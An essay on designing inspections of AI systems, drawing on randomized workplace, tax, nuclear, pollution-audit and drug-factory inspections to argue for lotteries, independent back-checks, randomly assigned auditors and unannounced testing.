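Random inspections also show whether inspecting does any good, which is hard to learn from targeted ones. Safety inspectors tend to visit workplaces after a bad year, and injuries often fall after a bad year even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which covers inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate.

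California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so researchers could compare them with similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of each. Levine (2012) reported in testimony to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no harm to their sales, credit ratings, employment or survival.

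A larger study used a lottery that OSHA had run. Each year from 1996 to 2011, OSHA asked employers in hazardous industries for their injury figures. In a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, it used these figures to make one list of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a second list of the roughly 7,000 with the next-highest. Local offices often couldn't inspect a whole list, so they entered the number they could inspect and software picked that many at random. In effect, OSHA was applying the fixed-rate rule to its weak files, mainly because it was short of inspectors.

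Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, reports 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, based on the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. It calls this "not yet strong evidence" because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The lower figure does not adjust for the control workplaces that OSHA inspected later.

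Even at the lower figure, the benefit of an inspection would far exceed its cost. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so 0.8 injuries cost about $43,000, while an inspection cost OSHA around $3,400. Live tests of AI systems will cost far more, and nobody has yet measured how much harm they prevent. An AI regulator that assigns some of its tests by lottery could eventually measure this by comparing later incidents at the firms it selected with those at the firms it didn't.

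The lottery also showed how OSHA could have chosen workplaces better. Johnson and colleagues trained one machine-learning model on half of the randomised workplaces to predict future injuries, and another to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent. They checked the predictions on the other half and repeated this with 250 different splits. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the models predicted the largest reduction. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, which is useful because harm is much easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

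The models used several years of each workplace's injuries along with its size, industry and inspection history, whereas OSHA had ranked workplaces mainly by a single year's injury rate. Models trained only on the earlier years gave similar benefits in the later ones, so OSHA could have used them at the time. Without the lottery, the researchers would have had few uninspected workplaces comparable to the inspected ones. The forecasts assume that employers would go on reporting injuries as before, which is less certain once they know that a model uses their reports.

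### Sampling the files that look safe

OSHA's lists of workplaces with high injury rates are an admitted-risk screen, because the employers who report the most injuries get the inspections. University of Pennsylvania researchers wrote in a post for the Center for Progressive Reform that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", workplaces that comply fully despite their high rates. They added that it also misses dangerous workplaces whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because no one has been seriously hurt yet.

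The current version of the programme tries to deal with this. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), an instruction to its local offices, covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees. OSHA lists those with high injury rates and those whose rates have risen for several years to at least twice the national average. It then adds two random samples:

- Workplaces that reported low injury rates, to check whether the reports are reliable.
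- Workplaces that failed to send in the required report, so that employers can't avoid an inspection by staying silent.

An AI regulator could copy both samples almost unchanged. The first puts even strong files at risk of a test, and it has an official purpose that a regulator can explain to a court or an annoyed firm. Under the second, a missing file is a ground for a test, much as it is under an incomplete-file screen.

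The instruction also makes it harder for a local office to abandon the lottery. Software draws the workplaces in batches of 5 to 50. The office may visit the workplaces in a batch in any order, but once it starts a batch, it has to complete it. Apart from a few permitted carry-overs, it must open every inspection in one batch before starting the next. It must also document each workplace it removes and keep the records for at least three years. These rules stop an inspector from redrawing until a more convenient list comes up, but they don't guarantee prompt inspections. In the older programme, OSHA had inspected only 73% of the drawn workplaces by the end of the following year.

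Some exemptions weaken the lottery. A workplace that has had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months is removed from the list, so its managers know it won't be inspected under this programme for a while. Members of OSHA's voluntary safety programmes are also removed. Exempting them is reasonable if only safe workplaces can join, but if membership depended mostly on paperwork, joining would be a form of polishing.

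The programme is also small. OSHA carried out 652 of these inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. It visits fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Most of its effort still goes to workplaces that look dangerous. In the lists that Johnson and colleagues studied, only about 7% of eligible entries were there because of doubts about their reporting.

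It is hard to say whether the samples keep employers honest. Johnson and colleagues report that OSHA's audits of randomly chosen reports found little misreporting, and that OSHA fined employers heavily when it found some. But the audits compared each report with the employer's own injury log, so they would miss an injury that a worker never mentioned or a manager never wrote down. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it drew a strong file by lottery and then only read more of the firm's documents.

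### Random tax audits and a combined rule

The American tax authority keeps its lottery separate from its targeting. Its National Research Program divides taxpayers into groups by income and the tax credits they claim, and draws a random sample from each. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, whereas in an ordinary audit they check only particular issues. The authority uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid ($441 billion in one estimate), to discover new kinds of evasion and to train its secret DIF score.

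Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid what they owe, and by 2022 the sample had been shrinking for several years. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work for the tax authority, asked whether a single set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and measure it. Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, works like this:

1. Train a model on past audits to predict how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
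2. If desired, audit a few returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. Convert the remaining predictions into scores that keep the same order. One setting controls how far apart the scores are. At one extreme they are almost equal, and at the other the riskiest returns stand far above the rest.
4. Sort the returns into groups with similar scores.
5. Give each group a probability in proportion to its average score, with a minimum so that the regulator never ignores the low-risk groups.
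6. Pick a group using these probabilities, then pick a return from it at random. Repeat until the audit budget runs out.
7. When the results arrive, weight each one by the inverse of the probability of choosing that return. Use the weighted results to estimate the average for all taxpayers, and retrain the model.

The weighting in step 7 allows targeted tests to count towards an unbiased estimate, including in the running example. Under the fixed-rate rule, a weak file has a 54.5% chance of a test and a strong file a 9.1% chance. Each fault found behind a weak file therefore counts as 1.8 faults, and each fault found behind a strong file as 11. Averaged over many years, the estimates are 16 faults behind weak files and 4 behind strong files, which are the true numbers. A single year's estimate can be far off. In about two years out of three, the regulator finds no fault behind a strong file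 and estimates that there are none. In most other years, it finds one and estimates 11.

Henderson and colleagues tried several rules on returns from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, where the right answers were already known. Each rule could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year late:

| Rule for choosing audits | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
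|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and its estimate had almost no bias. Its drawback is how much that estimate varied when the researchers repeated the exercise with different subsets of the data. A regulator that needs a reliable figure every year might prefer a separate random sample, or accept some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate.

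The greedy rule, which has no deliberate randomness, found the most money, although the differences between the three targeted rules were within the margin of error. This counts against the idea that a targeting model needs lottery tests to stay accurate. Henderson and colleagues suspect that the greedy rule explored by accident, because its predictions were so noisy that it often chose ordinary returns and its pool came from a random sample. They warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

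A more basic reason not to rely on this result for a paper screen is that the taxpayers had filed their returns years earlier, so they couldn't respond to the rule the researchers were trying out. A greedy rule does well on returns that stay the same, but firms that know the rule will learn which files it never picks.

An AI regulator with 20 tests a year can't train a model on hundreds of variables, but it can sort systems into two or three groups, fix a probability of testing for each group in advance, and weight the results accordingly. The fixed-rate rule already does this with weak and strong files. The regulator must record the probabilities before the draw, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards if an inspector has chosen by instinct.

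### The price of testing a sound system

In an honest year, about 7 of the regulator's 8 lottery tests go to sound systems. At half a million euros each, these tests cost about 3.5 million euros and find nothing. They also take up the firms' staff time and put their trade secrets at risk. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and that it can make them less compliant later. An AI firm that takes safety seriously could understandably resent a month of testing it did nothing to provoke.

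The lottery also leaves fewer tests for weak files, where faults are more common. With a loss of 10 million euros, the regulator could use 15 tests on weak files and 5 on the lottery without making polishing worthwhile. It would then find 10.6 faults a year, compared with 9.1 if it moved 3 of the tests on weak files to the lottery.

In return, the larger lottery gives the regulator a margin for error if polishing costs less than the assumed 6 million euros. With 5 lottery tests, firms have a reason to polish as soon as the cost drops below 5.9 million. With 8, they have none until it drops to about 4.5 million. If polishing costs 5 million, a regulator with 5 lottery tests gets 16 polished files and finds only 3.2 faults, while one with 8 still finds 9.1. The larger lottery is therefore worth having if the chance that polishing costs 5 million instead of 6 million is more than about one in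 five. Nobody has measured these costs for AI, so it would be rash to put the chance much lower than that.

With a loss of 40 million euros and a lottery of 8 tests, repairs are cheaper than polishing unless the price of polishing falls below 4.4 million. With a lottery of 5, that threshold is 5.6 million. Enlarging the sample is a poor reason to run the extra tests, since 3 more results a year hardly narrow the interval. A regulator that wants a better estimate should pool several years of lottery tests and state openly how wide the interval still is.

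None of this holds once firms can polish their documents with almost no effort, because the regulator then has to assign almost all of the 20 tests by lottery. It should use the few that remain to follow up information that the firms didn't write.

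## Checking files against independent measurements

A firm can polish its files with little effort as long as nobody checks their contents. A regulator can make polishing less reliable by repeating some of the firm's reported measurements and comparing the results. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades because plant operators declare more material than inspectors have time to measure.

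### Repeating a random sample

A nuclear operator gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of items, such as cans of plutonium oxide, with the weight of material in each. Inspectors count the items, pick some at random and measure those with their own instruments. If the results differ from the list by more than measurement error can explain, the operator has to account for the difference.

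The size of the sample depends on how many entries a cheat would have to falsify. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a store holds 200 cans with 0.8 kilograms in each, anyone who wants 8 kilograms must empty at least 10 cans, so the inspectors need a sample that will probably include at least one of those 10.

A regulator can treat the claims in an AI file the same way. If a file contains N claims, D of them are false and the regulator repeats n at random, the chance that it repeats at least one false claim is:

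P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose a file has 200 claims, 10 of them false, and a regulator picks 20 claims at random and repeats the measurements behind them. The probability that the first false claim is among the 180 left unchecked is 180/200. If it is, the probability that the second is also left unchecked is 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.34, so the regulator has a 66% chance of catching at least one false claim.

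| Claims repeated, out of 200 | Chance of catching at least one of 10 false claims | Chance of catching at least one of 2 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 19% |
| 40 | 90% | 36% |
| 51 | 95% | 45% |

Random sampling works well for exposing a file with many false claims, but it can easily miss one important lie. The regulator should therefore always repeat the tests behind the few most important claims, such as a claim that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and repeat a random sample of the others.

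The table assumes that a repeat always reveals whether a claim is false. But AI models often give different answers to the same question, so an honest result can fail to repeat exactly. If the regulator sets its tolerance so that 1 honest result in 20 falls outside it, a completely honest file has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 repeats, almost the same as the chance of catching the dishonest file. If only 1 honest result in 1,000 falls outside the tolerance, the chance of a false alarm drops to 2%, but the regulator misses small exaggerations.

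Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a thief can take a little material from many cans instead of emptying a few. They combine many quick measurements, which reveal an empty can, with a few precise ones, which reveal a small shortage. An AI regulator can also look at all its repeat tests together. If 16 of 20 come out worse than the firm reported, luck is a poor explanation, because honest reporting would lead to a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time.

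In the running example, suppose that polishing a file means adding 10 false claims to it, and that the regulator treats any file that fails a back-check as weak. If the regulator rechecks 20 of the file's 200 claims, polishing works only 34% of the time, so it saves a firm at most 3.4 million euros of its 10 million loss but costs 6 million. The 16 firms with a faulty system and a weak file would fix their systems instead, since a repair costs 8 million and doing nothing costs at least 8.3 million. If AI cut the cost of polishing to 0.6 million, the regulator would need to recheck 48 claims per file to get the same result.

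At the original cost of 6 million, it could skip checking a random third of the strong files without making polishing worthwhile, but that would still leave about a thousand repeats a year.

### Which claims someone else can repeat

| Claim in an AI file | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark | Yes, with the same model version, prompts and settings |
| Share of dangerous requests that the safeguards block | Yes, first with the developer's requests and then with new ones |
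| Selection rates of a hiring program for men and women | Yes, if the firm has kept the data |
| Result of a trial with human participants | In principle, but slowly and at a high cost |
| Computing power and data used in training | Rarely, because training the model again costs too much; an outsider can compare the firm's records |
| "We know of no other serious risk" | No |
| Promise to monitor the model after release | No, although the regulator can later see whether the firm kept it |

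Even the claims in the first rows often cannot be checked in practice, because published results usually lack details needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the sampling settings, as the Evaluation Cards data showed. A regulator can fix much of this by treating a result without these details as missing, which gives firms that want a strong file a reason to supply them.

The model may also have changed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. A developer should therefore keep a frozen copy of the version it tested, because otherwise it can blame every discrepancy on an update.

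A dishonest firm will try to put its false claims where nobody can check them. If 80 of the 200 claims can't be repeated and all 10 false ones are among them, the regulator will catch none, however many of the other 120 it repeats. The 66% figure applies only if the firm can't predict which claims are safe to falsify.

Checking a firm's claims also doesn't reveal what it has left out. Nuclear inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq declared, but they discovered its undeclared nuclear weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Even with perfect back-checks, an AI regulator would still need to live-test some systems with strong files, chosen by lottery, to look for dangers missing from the files.

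### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

A regulator with a few dozen specialists can't check a thousand claims itself, so it will probably depend on private auditors. The environmental regulator in Gujarat, which took part in the experiment with random inspections, also depended on private auditors. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed an annual report from an auditor they hired and paid.

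The scheme's formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some of the readings were presumably invented.

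The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
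- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. At that rate, repeating ten readings would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one false report.

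Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. They still weren't completely honest, and reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the back-checks. But this is a remarkable improvement, given that the pollution standards and the penalties for plants didn't change.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

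The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. They had more reason to fear penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

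Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does and how much it cost to reduce.

### Which of the changes worked

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. There is some evidence about two of them. When accuracy pay began, the pollution auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends, and there was no similar rise under the old system. The timing suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed in the same season.

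The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently repeated their readings at another such plant, probably because the auditors realised that someone might check them there too.

The effects of random assignment and central payment can't be separated. But the new system attracting better auditors can't explain the whole result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution for plants in the new system than for plants in the old one. This also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest just because they were earning more.

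The four changes probably depend on each other, so a government that adopts only one can't count on getting a quarter of the benefit. If a central fund pays more but nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket the extra money. Back-checks alone leave plants free to choose their auditor, so auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment alone doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A bonus for accuracy requires back-checks to measure that accuracy.

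### Auditors that developers choose

New American AI audit rules mostly resemble Gujarat's old system. According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of the most advanced AI developers. The law, introduced as SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement covers companies with revenues above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

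Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. Auditors must have suitable expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version.

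These rules are better than trusting the developer. An outside expert may notice what the developer's employees missed, and publication gives other researchers something to criticise. But the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. The requirements Cooley lists include neither random assignment nor back-checks, and Gujarat's rules on certification and rotation did not stop auditors from inventing results.

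The federal government has made a similar but voluntary arrangement. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards they must meet. The White House could still use the first year to check whether the audits are reliable by having a second organisation repeat a sample of each auditor's measurements.

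### New York City's hiring law

New York City already lets companies choose who audits their AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but employers often treat 0.8 as a warning line because American agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of discrimination.

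For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audits and 13 with notices telling applicants about the tools. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to cover it, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation or the tool isn't covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A company that can decide whether it needs a file can avoid scrutiny even more easily than by polishing one.

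Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. Refusing may have been rational, because the city's fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a bad result could help someone win a far more expensive discrimination case.

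Results vary more in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, published in 44 reports. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers published unflattering results.

The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the true values of 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people. One auditor graded tools as passing or failing various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it gave a failing grade.

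In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department hadn't followed its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

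The Comptroller's review rechecked the regulator's work, and other governments could copy it cheaply. But the Comptroller's staff compared documents with the rules and didn't rerun the hiring tools, so a neatly written audit with invented scores might have passed both reviews. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would bring it closer to checking the systems directly.

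Enforcement may improve for other reasons too. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner whose priorities include algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale also advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The department could start with the employers that say they have no tools to audit.

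### The case for letting developers pay

Private auditors paid by developers have advantages over government inspectors. Brundage and colleagues argue that a market of commercial and non-profit auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough technical skill, staff and speed. This concern is reasonable given the size of the AI Office. A private firm can pay more than a ministry and hire as soon as it has a client.

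Letting a developer choose its auditor can also save time. An auditor who already understands the developer's infrastructure doesn't have to learn it again every year, and the developer may share secrets more readily with a company it trusts. Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument, and suggest that the authority might assign an auditor for longer than one year in complicated settings.

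If only three organisations can test a model for biological weapons risks, choosing one at random won't do much to increase independence. It could also give the developer a less competent auditor than it would have chosen. A developer that wants to find its own faults has good reason to hire the best auditor available, and it would be a pity to prevent that.

Developers that mainly want a clean report will choose differently, however, and a regulator can't easily tell the two kinds apart. Brundage and colleagues recognise this risk and want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a non-profit body that audits the auditors under standards approved by the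 government. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so one might expect them to defend the current payment model more strongly than they do.

They also describe four levels of audit assurance. Only at the highest can an auditor rule out that the company has deceived it in a way that matters, and neither of the top two levels is technically feasible yet. Changing who pays the auditor would not make them feasible, but it would remove one reason for the auditor to ignore signs of deception.

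The expertise argument supports using private auditors, but only weakly supports letting developers choose them. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, charge developers a fee that covers the work, and assign auditors by draw for three years at a time. A short list would make the draw less random, but a developer still couldn't fire an auditor over an unwelcome result. A different organisation would then repeat 20% of the measurements, as in Gujarat. If a file had 200 repeatable claims and 10 were false, repeating 40 of them would give a 90% chance of catching at least one false claim.

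Where the law lets developers choose their auditors, as in Illinois, the authorities could start with back-checks and publish how often these fail to reproduce each auditor's figures. There is no evidence from Gujarat that this would be enough by itself, but it would at least make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor known for lenient reports and present it as independent.

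## Announced, periodic or surprise testing

The engineering colleges that repeated auditors' pollution readings at plants in Gujarat came without warning. With notice, a plant could have cut its pollution for a day. An AI developer could similarly prepare for a test, so a regulator must decide when to test the systems it has chosen and how much notice to give. Drug and device inspectors have tried most of the options.

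### How American drug inspectors choose factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories worldwide that make drugs for the American market. Until 2012, it had to inspect every American factory at least once every two years. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) describes how Congress then replaced the fixed interval with a schedule based on a risk model.

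The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) explains that the FDA's model scores each factory, its products and the time since its last inspection. By law, the FDA must consider factors including past violations, recalls and the danger of the product. A manufacturer can do little to change these factors by rewriting a document, so they are a safer basis for targeting inspections than the quality of a file.

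The FDA also treats an inspection as mandatory if it has never visited a factory or hasn't been there for five years. Deadlines like this use up capacity. After the pandemic stopped most visits, overdue factories made up more than 80% of the routine inspections planned for fiscal year 2022, compared with 30% two years earlier. That left few visits for the other factories that the model ranked as most dangerous. If the AI regulator with 100 systems and 20 tests promised to test every system every five years, it would need all 20 tests to do so and could never retest a worrying system early.

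The FDA may request records before a visit or in place of one. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that the agency seldom used this power before the pandemic. For example, it used records to oversee 10 factories that travel warnings kept it from inspecting routinely. During the pandemic, it relied much more on records, video calls and foreign regulators' inspection reports. These replaced its own visit in about 50–60% of the cases where it would otherwise have inspected a factory before approving a drug.

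Records can reveal serious problems. In fiscal year 2024, eight of the 13 warning letters that the FDA sent to sites in China resulted from records requests, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. But GAO says that reviewing records does not replace a routine inspection. Unlike a regulator with a paper screen, the FDA can inspect a factory because of bad records without permanently exempting factories whose records are good.

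The FDA sometimes skips the factory inspection before it approves a drug. It may do so if the factory has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product and there are no new concerns. This resembles the Code of Practice's exemption for "similarly safe" AI models, except that the FDA relies on an earlier inspection and makes the comparison itself.

### Surprise visits in India

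Inspectors have almost always visited American drug factories without warning. They have usually given foreign factories notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks, partly because inspectors need visas. The foreign factories have often supplied the interpreter as well.

Eban (2019), a journalist who spent a decade investigating generic drugs, describes how Indian manufacturers used advance notice of FDA inspections. Companies arranged the inspectors' travel, hotel staff passed on their itineraries, and executives shared the information in a WhatsApp group. In January 2014, the FDA's India office began inspecting with little or no notice. It booked travel through the American embassy because its own office had leaked information.

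The first target was a factory owned by Ranbaxy, a company that had pleaded guilty to crimes involving falsified data. The FDA had planned to arrive on a Monday but moved the visit to Sunday in case the date had leaked. Two inspectors found dozens of workers backdating training, laboratory and cleaning records, and a notebook that listed the documents they still had to forge. Another company had perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that didn't exist. One FDA investigator said companies could do a lot to prepare if they had a weekend's notice.

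Eban reports that the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. Surprise can't explain the whole increase. Madhyamam's *Concerns raised by US Congress panel over effectiveness of FDA inspections* quotes a congressional letter saying that the agency had chosen sites where it already suspected significant problems. Even announced visits to those sites would probably have found more problems than usual. The notebook is better evidence than the percentage because it shows how a factory used the time before a visit.

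The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015. It told GAO that it lacked a proper protocol and criteria for judging the results, and that it needed to analyse the data it had. Eban suspects that the agency ended the programme because of political pressure to approve more cheap drugs. Whatever the motive, the lack of criteria made the programme easy to stop. A regulator that starts surprise testing should write down at the outset how it will judge whether the surprise tests are worthwhile.

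The FDA began its second inspection pilot in India and China in March 2022. It plans to compare about 250 inspections with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024, it had started 142 inspections, 110 of them at short notice. Short-notice inspections need two investigators for safety, whereas one used to be enough for most visits. Twice, the FDA arrived to find another country's regulator already there, and one factory had gone out of business. None of these problems was serious enough to make the agency redesign the pilot.

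Even 500 inspections may not be enough to show whether surprise leads to more serious findings. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections led to the most serious finding. If surprise raised that rate by 60%, to about 21%, a comparison of 250 surprise inspections with 250 announced ones would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. An AI regulator running 20 tests a year would need 25 years to complete 500, so it will have to rely on evidence from other fields or pool its results with other regulators.

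The FDA didn't wait for the final results either before deciding to expand surprise inspections abroad. It was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*, and officials had told GAO that the full evaluation would take several years. Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* gives the date of the decision as 6 May 2025 and notes that no law had ever required the FDA to give foreign manufacturers notice.

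The FDA justified the expansion mainly as fairness to American companies, which get no such warning. It added that its inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had time to prepare. The higher rate is a good reason to inspect foreign factories more often, but it doesn't show how much more the inspectors would find without notice.

### The breast implants that passed every audit

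The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, was a notified body, the kind of organisation that will also assess some AI systems. TÜV reviewed the design documents and audited PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with notice. It never examined the business records or had an implant tested.

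PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees hid the unapproved gel and the documents about it before each visit. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women worldwide already had PIP implants. TÜV might have caught it much earlier by comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as C-219/15. In February 2017, the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But a certifier that sees only documents and rehearsed visits will seldom come across such evidence.

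The EU had already begun to change its approach in 2013, when the European Commission recommended regular unannounced audits. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since 2021, made them compulsory. A notified body must now audit the manufacturer without warning, at a random time, at least once every five years, and must keep its plan for these audits secret. It must also test a sample of devices, taken from the production line or the market, to check that they match the technical documentation.

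Manufacturers can still predict some visits under this rule. If a notified body never does more than the minimum, a manufacturer that has gone four years without a surprise visit knows one is due in the fifth. But sampling implants from hospital shelves would have been a serious problem for PIP, because hiding the gel in the factory doesn't change what is inside them. For AI, the equivalent is to test the version of a system that customers use and compare it with the one in the file. Before the July amendments, Annex VII of the AI Act required periodic audits of certified systems but didn't require any of them to be unannounced.

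### What happens on the days between tests

PIP had to deceive its visitors, but a polluter can get a similar advantage without hiding anything when all measurement dates are public. Many American air pollution monitors measure fine particles on only one day in six, following a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), by the economist Eric Zou, uses satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

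The air in monitored areas was about 1.6% more polluted when the monitors were off. The difference is small, but it averages over every source of pollution in an area, including many whose owners don't know the monitoring schedule. The difference came mainly from lower pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

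An AI developer could time its compliance to a test calendar much more closely than a city can, because changing a setting takes less time than changing a factory. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 million euros a year to run, and a firm loses 40 million if a test finds it switched off. If the regulator tests each of 100 systems once every five years on a known date, the firm will run the safeguard only in the year of its test. Now suppose the regulator does the same number of tests but draws 20 of the systems each year without announcing which. Leaving the safeguard off then costs the firm 8 million a year on average, so it runs the safeguard all the time.

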